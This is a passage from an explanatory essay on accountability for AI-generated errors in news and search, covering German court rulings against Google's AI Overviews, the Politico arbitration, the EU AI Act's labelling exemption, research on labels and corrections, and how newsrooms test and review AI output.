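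On 20 January, someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination suggested by Google's autocomplete. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to the overview, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions and billed them for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that never took place. It also included advice for readers on what to do.

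Google's model had conflated the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers had difficulty getting the text removed. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company.

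German law distinguishes between those who directly infringe another's rights and those who only contribute to the infringement. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, put ordinary search engines in the second group. A search engine has no contact with whoever wrote the pages it lists, and people could hardly use the internet without one, so it has to act only after receiving a specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered its overviews because they merely displayed other people's information.

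The Munich judges disagreed. The overviews answered the question in new wording, under headings that none of the sources used. Most importantly, they contained accusations that did not appear on any of the linked pages. The judges held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms. They also did not think the internet would become unusable without the summaries, since the ordinary list of links would still be there.

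They also saw a gap in protection for people who are falsely accused. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be held responsible for a false accusation that took some work to disprove.

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. In response, the court cited a principle from German press law, which protects people from a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. A reader who finds a complete answer at the top of the page has little reason to look further. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

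That last point is strong, though it goes a little too far. A summary can still help people decide which pages to read, even if they shouldn't rely on it. But Google put the answer first and began it with "Yes", which does little to encourage people to read the sources.

Google also pointed to customers' complaints about the publishers on review sites. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), Google had to prove the factual accusations because they damaged the publishers' reputation, and the court found that the complaints didn't prove them. The complaints were about poor service and order processing, not about customers being tricked into subscriptions. The publishers lost on two smaller points. They had to disprove a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the court considered it less damaging, and they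 hadn't done so. Another statement they objected to didn't appear in either overview.

The court treated the claim that the business was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. But it gave this opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it didn't express anyone's conviction. The opinion also rested on a false connection to other companies. If human conviction matters in this way, a newspaper publisher might be better protected if an editor had read and adopted an AI-written opinion than if it had published the opinion unread, though the court didn't have to decide this.

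### How far the ruling reaches

In an interim order, the court barred Google from repeating the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and required it to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. The court did not award damages. Such an order requires only that the defendant caused the infringement, not that it was careless.

Google had argued that the order was unnecessary because the text was already gone. The court rejected this argument because the algorithms might produce the accusations again. That risk is much smaller when a newspaper deletes a false sentence from its archive.

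The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview only after somebody complains. They didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. If a complaint is necessary, Google mainly needs a department that reads complaints and compares the overview with its sources. If it isn't, Google risks a court order as soon as an overview makes a false and damaging claim, so it has to prevent such claims in advance.

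In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article on the University of Oxford's law blog, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. Google rejects the theory. It told The Decoder, for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web. But the court could not find the accusations in any of the linked pages, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. According to Foo (2026) in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Google announced on 12 June that it planned to appeal. It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. The ruling was not yet final when Connor covered it for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

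Another German court has since followed it. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor and former professor whose colleague found a false answer about him on 28 August in AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes longer answers with AI. The answer attributed another professor's criminal conviction, suspension and employment disputes to him. He asked Google that day to delete the text, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either.

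The regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text on 24 September, 27 days after the colleague's discovery. It relied on the Munich reasoning and on Google's refusal to act once it knew about the error. This makes the case easier than one in which nobody had complained.

The Aachen judges thought checking would have been simple. They wrote that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This may have worked here, but it is risky as a general method, because a model that has mixed up two professors may do so again, or may confirm an objection that is wrong. It is safer to compare the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed.

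German law generally allows damaging factual statements if they are true, so an accurate overview is usually lawful. In September 2025, according to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. All of these decisions came from regional courts, and the Federal Court of Justice could take a different view.

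### What would happen in an American court?

In the United States, someone who sues for damages over a false statement also has to prove fault. Private individuals generally have to show at least negligence. Since New York Times v. Sullivan in 1964, public officials have had to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this requirement to other public figures.

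This fits a fabrication poorly because nobody at Google read the overview before it appeared, so nobody there knew it was false. After a complaint, a company that keeps showing the accusation can no longer claim it did not know.

An American court gave more weight to warnings about AI errors than the Munich court did. In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It considered the company's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist had neither believed nor published the claim. Walters had also failed to prove fault or harm. The publishers in Munich had a better case on the facts because the accusation appeared in a public search engine, but the two courts also differed in how much checking they expected of a reader.

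A platform might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If an American court agreed with the Munich judges that an overview is Google's own statement, this defence would fail, because the information would come from Google.

Many American courts recognise a "wire service defence", which gives some protection to a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable agency without any reason to doubt it. This limits the principle that publishers are responsible for everything they print. The defence would help a paper that had run a false Reuters story more than one that had bought sixty-four pages from a comics supplier without asking who edited them.

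A fabricated quotation isn't automatically defamatory. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a speaker's words doesn't amount to actual malice unless it materially changes their meaning. The false Poilievre quotation was harsher than his public statements, but he had criticised the same defectors, so a lawsuit over it would probably have been difficult.

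The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued both Microsoft and the website BNN Breaking for defamation in the Irish High Court. BNN, which used AI to rewrite other outlets' stories, had put his photo on a report about a different Irish broadcaster who was facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct. Microsoft's news portal MSN then showed the story to readers in Ireland.

Fanning had good reason not to sue only BNN. A little-known website may have no money or may disappear, and without MSN far fewer people in Ireland would have seen the story. But MSN passed on an article that another company had written, whereas in the Munich case Google's own model wrote the accusation. The Munich reasoning about a platform's own words therefore wouldn't settle a case like Fanning's. A court would also have to consider how MSN chose its sources and what it did to check them.

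Defamation law does not cover most of the errors since 2023. CNET's mistake about compound interest could have cost readers money, but neither that mistake nor the invention of ten novels damaged anyone's reputation.

### Europe's exemption for reviewed text

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach by making disclosure depend partly on whether someone has accepted responsibility in advance. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated or AI-altered. A publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

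The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The July 2026 amendment postponed a separate part of the Act, the duties for high-risk AI systems.

A good argument for the exemption is that when an editor has reviewed a text and the publisher takes responsibility for it, readers can treat it like any other article and complain to the same people. Without the exemption, publishers might also have to label much of their output, including articles in which software had only rewritten a few sentences.

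But the exemption depends on whether review took place, not on whether it worked. CNET said that editors had reviewed all its AI-drafted explainers, and CNET was plainly responsible for them. If the rule had applied, CNET would have had a strong claim to the exemption, even though it later corrected more than half of the explainers. The Bee would have a similar claim for its story about Eric Swalwell. A publisher would have no such claim for text that software posts to its site without an editor.

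This gives a publisher that dislikes labels a reason to have somebody look at every text, which is better than nothing, but also a reason to keep that look as short as possible. The article sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open a source. A regulator would have to decide how brief a check can be and still count as a review.

The Act also does little for people harmed by a false text. The Munich court considered whether the Act applied to the publishers' case and found that, beyond their existing legal remedies, it only let them complain to the market surveillance authority. The publishers won under Germany's ordinary civil law, most of which long predates language models.

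### The arbitration at Politico

Journalists at Politico, the American political news company, held their employer accountable for two AI tools without having to prove that anyone had been defamed. Their union, the PEN Guild, had negotiated a contract in 2024 with enforceable rules on AI.

According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the terms required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. They also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

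In 2024, Politico used a tool called Live Summaries to cover the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It posted the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing, bypassing the system journalists normally used to publish. The summaries contained factual errors, lacked context and broke the company's style rules, and Politico didn't correct them.

The other tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote reports of about 500 words for subscribers to Politico's professional service. No editor reviewed the reports, which had headlines and cited articles by Politico's journalists. The arbitrator found "glaring errors" and misreadings that would not have met the newsroom's standards. A reader who saw a journalist's work cited could easily have assumed that the journalist agreed with the report.

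TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025), a syndicated article and a weaker source, describes two errors by Politico's report tool. The tool reportedly invented lobbying causes for a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" and treated Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. According to the same article, Politico argued that the tool was outside the newsroom and not covered by the union's contract because engineers had made it.

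If TokenRing describes the defence correctly, it had some logic, because a union contract for journalists doesn't normally govern everything a company's engineers build. But the tool relied on the journalists' articles and carried Politico's brand, and subscribers had no reason to care which department made it. If the argument had succeeded, a publisher could have avoided its newsroom's standards by giving the work to another department.

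The two sides went to a hearing on 11 July 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*. On 26 November the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in its use of both tools. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. That phrase limits his finding to the two unedited products he was judging, one of them from 2024.

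Most of what the public knows about the ruling comes from the union, which won. Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025) also attributes the findings to the union. However, the outcome supports the union's account. After months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the live summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

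The contract had a clear advantage over defamation law, because the union could enforce the duty of oversight without waiting for an error to damage someone's reputation. But enforcement was slow, because the union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and the ruling came 15 months later, long after the convention and the election that followed. A subscriber who had relied on a false report could not have brought the case, because only the union and the company were parties to the contract.

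## Do labels, corrections and pauses repair the harm?

Politico prevented new errors by shutting down its report tool, but this did not help any subscriber who had already relied on a false report. Most responses to AI errors have the same limit, whether publishers and vendors change what they tell readers, the published record, their own rules or the product itself.

| What changes | Examples | Who can benefit |
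|---|---|---|
| What readers are told | Apple's label on news summaries | People who notice the label |
| The record | The New York Times's correction of the Poilievre quotation; McClatchy's silent edit | Later readers, and earlier ones if they see a correction |
| The rules | The Sun-Times's standards for licensed content | Future readers, if staff follow the rules |
| The product | CNET's pause; Apple's suspension of news summaries | Future readers, while the product is off |

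### What readers do with an AI label

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum. The article looked like a BBC News page. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, it ended with an AI icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. This label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4 per cent of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy, but had no measurable effect on support for it.

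The experiment didn't compare true articles with false ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested both true and false headlines in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* and found that the label lowered belief in both, even when a person had written the headline.

This distrust may be reasonable. Russell and colleagues found that newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated contain false claims far more often than other articles, so a reader with no other information has good reason to be more careful with AI text. But few of the AI articles in that study carried a label, and publishers that disclose their use of AI may also check its output better.

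A label would do more good if it led people to check the source. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested whether labels do this with 40 people recruited around a research campus. Everyone first read four short articles without a label. In two more sessions, one group read articles with a one-line label, and the other read articles with a label that described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source.

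| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

These figures are promising but weak evidence. They come from only 34 people, and everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the extra checking may reflect growing familiarity with the tokens. The overall difference in subscriptions between detailed labels and no labels also fell just short of statistical significance. When asked why they had checked a source, more people mentioned interest in the topic than trust.

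The researchers excluded the other six participants for not noticing or reading the label in at least one session, although the instructions had told them to read it. People skimming the news on a phone will probably miss labels more often.

Participants who checked a source in this experiment saw only a news organisation's logo and a headline. A check like that wouldn't have exposed the false quotations at Ars Technica, because the blog post they supposedly came from was real.

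Publishers have a reason to keep labels short, since detailed ones may lose them money. Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed label, yet people who saw it were the least willing to subscribe.

### How much AI text has no label

Russell and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text and classifies it as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, meaning that some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated. AI-generated and mixed articles together made up 9.1 per cent of the total. Their share was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones.

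The researchers checked 200 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper. Only seven of the articles disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions, and two banned it.

The detector can be wrong about any of these articles, but false alarms probably don't explain the total. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. But the opinion articles came from three national newspapers, and the detector may make more mistakes with the formulaic prose of a small paper's weather report.

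A comparison with a second detector, GPTZero, shows why Pangram's totals are more reliable than its labels for single articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4 per cent of a sample that Pangram had labelled human-written, but to only 78.4 per cent of a sample labelled AI-generated. If GPTZero was right every time they disagreed, about a fifth of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated would be human-written, and many journalists would have been wrongly suspected. But Pangram would also have missed some AI-generated articles, so the AI-generated share, leaving mixed articles aside, would rise only from 5.2 to about 5.6 per cent.

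For articles in the mixed category, the detector can't show whether AI wrote half of the article or polished some of its sentences, and many readers would want to know only about the first. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector and benefits from concern about hidden AI text.

Even with these limits, the study suggests that readers learn almost nothing from the absence of a label. If the study's rates of AI use and disclosure held generally, 91 of every 1,000 articles would contain AI text, and about three of those would have a label. Of the 997 articles without a label, 88, or about one in eleven, would still contain AI text. Wang and colleagues warn that labelling some text may make people trust unlabelled text more, because they assume that a person wrote it.

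Some publishers do not try to label all AI use. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Wall Street Journal allowed its opinion writers to use AI without requiring them to disclose it. Some were probably using it already. In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 5 per cent of the Journal's opinion articles, compared with 0.7 per cent of its other articles.

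### A reporter's name on an "Express Desk" story

Cleveland.com, the online home of Ohio's Plain Dealer, set up an AI "rewrite desk" in January 2026. Reporters send their notes and quotations to an editor, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check. The site's editor, Chris Quinn, argues the desk gives reporters an extra day a week for reporting. He also expects reporters covering three outlying counties to file four stories a day.

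Accounts of the labelling differ. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), most of these stories carry only the reporter's name. "Advance Local Express Desk" joins the byline when the reporter did little more than forward a press release or a meeting transcript. Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*, say that every AI-drafted story ends with a note mentioning AI tools and staff review. Both accounts can be right if stories with an ordinary byline also had the note. But Quinn told CJR that AI was a tool like Microsoft Excel, and that the newsroom had never disclosed its use of Excel.

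The comparison with Excel works for the reporting, since a reporter who has interviewed farmers deserves the byline even if the AI wrote the article. It works less well for errors, because Excel doesn't invent quotations. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, acknowledged that the AI sometimes got quotations wrong. She said in February that none of its errors had been published. Current and former staff members were less confident, and one told Oremus and Nover that the AI stories had minimal guardrails. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor reviewed every story.

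In the first week of September, the site put the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon, on an Express Desk story about the departure of a county's law director. Durbin wrote on X on 7 September that she "did not write or review a word of it" and that it didn't draw on her earlier reporting. By the next morning, when Harrison Dupré reported the case, the site had removed her name and added a note that "a reporter's byline was added to the story in error".

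Quinn called it "a simple mistake" caused by a miscommunication between editors, in a reply quoted in Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026). He said the paper had corrected it as soon as it learned of Durbin's post. Nobody had reported a factual error in the text, but the false byline misinformed readers about which reporter was responsible for the story. The note also left out whether another reporter had done the final check that Quinn had described.

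Dynamics of Writing, a blog about journalism teaching, argues that the mistake damages trust in the rest of the paper. Readers who distrusted only the Express Desk could previously rely on a story with Durbin's byline, but now they have to wonder whether she wrote it. One wrong byline is weak evidence against a whole newsroom, but readers can't check bylines themselves, and even Durbin, who could, found the error only after the story was published.

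### Fifty-two articles in a day

Quartz, a business news site, put a real name on its articles but told readers little about who was checking them. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) found that Cris Tolomia, who appears to be a digital marketing expert, had written at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to drug research. Waugh estimated that Tolomia wrote about 20,000 words a day, most of it rewritten from other sources. One AI detector classed a Quartz feature as entirely AI-written.

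Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves a little over nine minutes for each. If Tolomia works alone, that time has to cover finding the story, producing the draft, checking it against the source and publishing it. The site doesn't make clear whether anyone else helps. *Quartz after the obituary* (Hobson, 2026) found "few clues" on the homepage ten days later about how much of the journalism came from AI.

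Quartz could add a label to every article in an afternoon, which would tell readers more about how it makes them. The label wouldn't protect readers from errors, because it wouldn't give anyone more time to check the articles. A way to report mistakes might do more. Tolomia had no biography or email address on the site, so a reader who spotted an error couldn't write to the person named on the article. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, participants saw a contact address as a step towards accountability, and some wanted one when they had only the one-line label.

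### Do corrections reach the people who saw the error?

A correction can repair a false belief only if the person who holds it sees and accepts the correction. Research on fact-checks suggests that getting people to accept a correction is easier than getting them to see it. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks.

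But participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018) combined a survey of 2,525 Americans with records of the websites they had visited around the 2016 election. It found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read false stories.

A persuasive correction can have little overall effect if few of the people who saw the error also see the correction. If 5 per cent of them see it, and it lowers their belief by 0.59 points, the average reduction among everyone who saw the error is only 0.03 points (0.05 × 0.59). The 5 per cent is hypothetical, and a correction on the same page may lower belief by more or less than a fact-check on another site. But few people reread a news article, so a note added to one mostly informs people who never saw the mistake.

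Even people who accept a correction may go on using the false information. In an experiment from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, though they did so less when the correction came with another cause.

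The New York Times's correction of the Poilievre quotation was good in that it explained where the false words had come from and the corrected article included a real quotation, but the correction came late.

Publishers may also have a reason to avoid corrections. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that retractions by news outlets made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust. A silent edit like McClatchy's avoids that loss of trust, but it doesn't alert readers who had already credited one woman's statement to another.

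Withdrawing the whole article causes different problems. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter who had turned ChatGPT's paraphrase into quotations, asked the site to pull his story when he realised his mistake, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Removing the story stopped new readers from seeing the false quotations on the site, but it also removed the accurate reporting around them. Scott Shambaugh, whom the story misquoted, also needed a public explanation, because readers can't learn from a missing page that he never said those words.

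Some publishers withdraw articles because of how the author wrote them. Tobitt reports that the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. Removing an article may be a fair way to enforce a rule, but people who had already read it don't learn whether anything in it was wrong.

### The New York Times's reminder to freelancers

On 12 May 2026, eleven days after correcting the Poilievre quotation, the New York Times emailed its freelancers a "periodic reminder" about AI, which Pugliese reproduced in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Freelancers may not submit anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, and they may not put their drafts into such tools. They may use AI for general brainstorming, and for reporting on the tools themselves if the Times agrees in writing.

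CJR found the timing of the email to freelancers strange because the false quotation had come from a staff member, the Canada bureau chief. A Times spokesperson replied that the email was unrelated to recent events and that the paper regularly sends freelancers updated guidance.

The spokesperson may well be right. Large organisations do send such reminders, and nothing published contradicts the claim. The Times also had a good reason to remind freelancers, because it had dropped one in March over an AI-assisted book review. But an unrelated email doesn't count as a response to the Poilievre error, and if the email was meant as a response, it went to the wrong people.

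The rule would not have helped much against that error. A reporter who mistakes an AI summary for a transcript doesn't know that the quotation is AI-generated, and can submit the article honestly believing it follows the policy. Such rules work better against someone who knowingly has a chatbot write a paragraph.

In the email, The Times also explained why freelancers should meet the standards of its staff: "Readers do not distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists at The Times." That is a good argument against treating the two groups separately, since a false quotation misleads readers just as much when a bureau chief supplies it.

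### What a pause can and can't do

Pausing a product is the surest way to prevent more errors from it, because a pause doesn't depend on readers noticing a label or reporters following a rule. But it also withholds the texts the product gets right. If a tool makes a serious error in 1 per cent of its texts, holding back 1,000 texts prevents 10 serious errors and withholds 990 sound texts. A pause is easier to justify for crime reports, where errors can do more harm, than for school soccer scores.

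The benefit of a pause ends when the product returns, unless the company has fixed something in the meantime. A pause alone also doesn't help people who have already read an error. CNET did more for these readers by reviewing its AI-drafted articles during its pause and adding notes to the ones it corrected. Apple had no such archive of summaries to review.

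## Which checks stopped errors before readers saw them?

CNET published its correction notes after readers had seen the errors. A check before publication can stop an error from reaching readers, but examples are hard to find because publishers rarely announce them.

A check deserves credit only if somebody has recorded errors it stopped or measured how many it stops. A policy that a person reviews everything doesn't meet that standard, since CNET and the owner of the Sacramento Bee both had one. A rule about the finished text doesn't meet it either. When Ars Technica retracted its article about Scott Shambaugh, it wrote that direct quotations must always reflect what a source said. That rule is right, but somebody still has to compare the quotation with the source.

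In the clearest successes, editors at two small Toronto magazines stopped errors from reaching readers by questioning their writers. The Washington Post ran a much larger check on an AI product in 2025, found many faults and released the product anyway.

### The Washington Post's podcast scripts

On 10 December 2025 the Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast, which turns its articles into audio briefings based on each listener's reading history. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, explains the process in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025). She says one language model converts an article into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy. A synthetic voice then reads the assembled episode.

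The Post's product team had built a scoring algorithm to test the scripts for factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Human testers also marked scripts as pass or fail, which for the newsroom meant publishable or not. Citing the company's internal review, Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68 and 84 per cent of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing.

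The reviewers wrote that "further small prompt changes are unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes". The product review team still recommended going ahead, with a label describing the tool as a work in progress, and said it would work with the newsroom on the remaining problems.

The day after the Washington Post released its AI-generated podcasts, Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025) reported that staff had found errors in the live episodes. These ranged from mispronunciations to misattributed or invented quotations, and some episodes presented a source's opinion as the Post's own position. Some people in the newsroom said a human journalist could be fired for such mistakes.

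The failure rate may overstate how many scripts contained errors, because the Post had told testers to fail a script when in doubt, and a script can be unpublishable without containing a false statement. But even if half of the failures were overcautious, 34 to 42 per cent of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. Tani doesn't report how many scripts the testers read, or whether the second model had already vetted them. If it had, most scripts were still below the newsroom's standard after the automatic check. Otherwise, we can learn little about that check from the test, though the complaints after the release show that it missed serious errors.

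The Post responded that the podcast was still in beta, a public test version. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*) that digital products normally go through such a stage and launch fully only if customers like them. This argument has some merit, since a company can't learn how people use a product without letting some people use it, and a senior product manager at a rival news organisation told Tani that personalisation is among the features users request most.

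Beta testing works best for faults that users can recognise. Listeners will notice and complain if a podcast stops halfway through, but probably not if it includes a plausible invented quotation. The app advises listeners to verify the information against the original articles, but Kattleman told NPR that the podcasts were meant for younger listeners on the go, when it is hard to look anything up.

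The Post could also have reviewed more of the output, even though the episodes were personalized. If it had made one script for each article and reused it in every episode that covered the article, an editor could have approved the script once for all listeners. Letting listeners choose hosts and styles would have created more versions to review, so the Post might have had to offer fewer choices. That seems a reasonable trade-off for keeping invented quotations out.

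Red Ventures had a similar experience with CNET's tool in 2022, when its internal tests found false sentences and copied phrases shortly before CNET published both. In each case, testing found the problem, but management could go ahead anyway. Tani's account mentions no pass mark that the podcast had to reach before release, and without one a test can inform the decision to release but can't prevent it. With template automation, by contrast, developers changed the rule behind each fault, so testing improved the product directly.

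The Post was still experimenting with personalised podcasts in May 2026, according to *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a Me, Myself, and AI interview with the Post's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla. Running the same pass-or-fail test again would be an easy way to find out whether the scripts have improved.

### Trials with editors

Other publishers have tried AI text on a small scale under supervision. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment at the Daily Beast, an American news site, with AI-written "cheats", which are 150-word news summaries. An error got through despite the experiment's safeguards.

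That one error doesn't show how well the safeguards worked. They may have stopped thirty others, which would mean they worked very well, or the software may have made only that one error, in which case they stopped none.

Business Insider ran a month-long pilot in 2025 with stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that the subjects included obituaries of chief executives, politics briefs and lottery jackpots, and that human editors oversaw the stories. This oversight is again a policy, but a pilot is a good opportunity to measure it, because somebody is already reading every draft. The results would have to be separate for each type of story, because an editor can check a jackpot on the lottery's website in seconds, whereas an obituary may contain thirty facts from a dozen places.

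The obvious way to measure review is to log every factual correction that editors make to a draft. The log would show what they caught, but not what they missed. To estimate that, two editors can check the same drafts without seeing each other's notes. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake:

estimated errors = (found by editor A × found by editor B) ÷ found by both

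Suppose A finds 12 errors in 200 summaries, B finds 10, and they have 8 in common. A has found 8 of B's 10, so A's catch rate is about 80 per cent, and the total number of errors is about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they have found 14 different errors, so both missed about one.

If each editor spent ten minutes on each summary, the trial would take about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of one person's work. A large publisher could spare that time, but the result would be imprecise. If an editor caught 8 out of 10 errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The method also assumes that the two editors' misses are unrelated. If both read the draft without opening the source, they will miss the same invented quotation, and the estimated number of errors will be too low.

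A publisher could solve both problems by planting errors, as the researchers did in the experiments with doctors and radiologists. It could put 100 false statements into copies of old drafts, including some that an editor can find only by opening the source. If editors caught 80, their true detection rate would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent. The copies should stay outside the publishing system so that none is published by mistake.

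### Limiting the model to a publisher's own articles

Some publishers try to prevent errors earlier by controlling what the model reads. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, reported that The New York Times began showing AI summaries to a small share of its site search users in the summer of 2026. The summaries draw only on the paper's own journalism, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*.

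Limiting an AI tool's sources to a newspaper's archive ought to prevent many errors. Suzgun and colleagues traced most of the chatbot errors they studied to the wrong source or the lack of a useful one, and an archive at least excludes content farms and other papers' satire.

A model can still make things up when it is given only a newsroom's own reporting. Kattleman told Chappell that everything in the Post's podcasts was based on Post journalism, but they still contained invented quotations. According to Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, Politico promised subscribers that its report tool would use information collected by its own reporters, but the staff union complained that the tool still described lobbying by a fictional guild of basket weavers.

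An archive also contains outdated articles, such as the Idaho Statesman's January story about the brewery closing. A tool that finds such a story but not the follow-up will repeat the old news.

Omissions are another weakness. In *Superpoderes para los periodistas*, García Avilés (2025) describes a research assistant that journalists at the Danish newspaper Politiken can use to question their group's archive. A reporter might ask who has criticised the health minister in the past five years, and in what context. If the tool names five critics and cites an article for each, the reporter can check them quickly. But the reporter could discover a missing sixth critic only by searching the archive, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

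García Avilés is enthusiastic about the tool and says it saves hours, but gives no accuracy figures. The group has been working on AI since 2019 and has still had problems. In Politiken's *Medier bliver nødt til at blive bedre til at forklare* (2026), a column about the Danish debate over AI in the media, editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler listed the paper's error-ridden 2025 fact box alongside Berlingske's AI errors. She argued that the press must disclose and correct its mistakes and allow open discussion of them.

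Chris Moran of the Guardian is more sceptical about answers drawn from an archive. At the Reuters Institute's conference, he doubted that text written by someone else's model becomes Guardian journalism just because the model searched the Guardian's archive. No one at the paper would have commissioned or edited the answer, and he thought its quality would be hard to measure. He had a little more confidence in using AI to turn a finished article into an easy-read version, which is simplified according to set rules.

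Moran gave reasons for this preference but no error rates. One practical advantage is that a reviewer checking a rewritten article knows which text to compare it with. An answer from an archive may combine sentences from twenty articles, which the reviewer has to find before checking it.

### How a program compares a summary with its source

Software can do some of this comparison. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) reports on a workshop where Hilke Schellmann and Loreben Tuquero described several layers of verification, including matching quotations against documents, calling sources back and running AI detectors. For a publisher's own AI summaries, matching the text against the source is more promising than running a detector, which is little use when the publisher already knows that a model wrote them.

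Take an invented article about a library:

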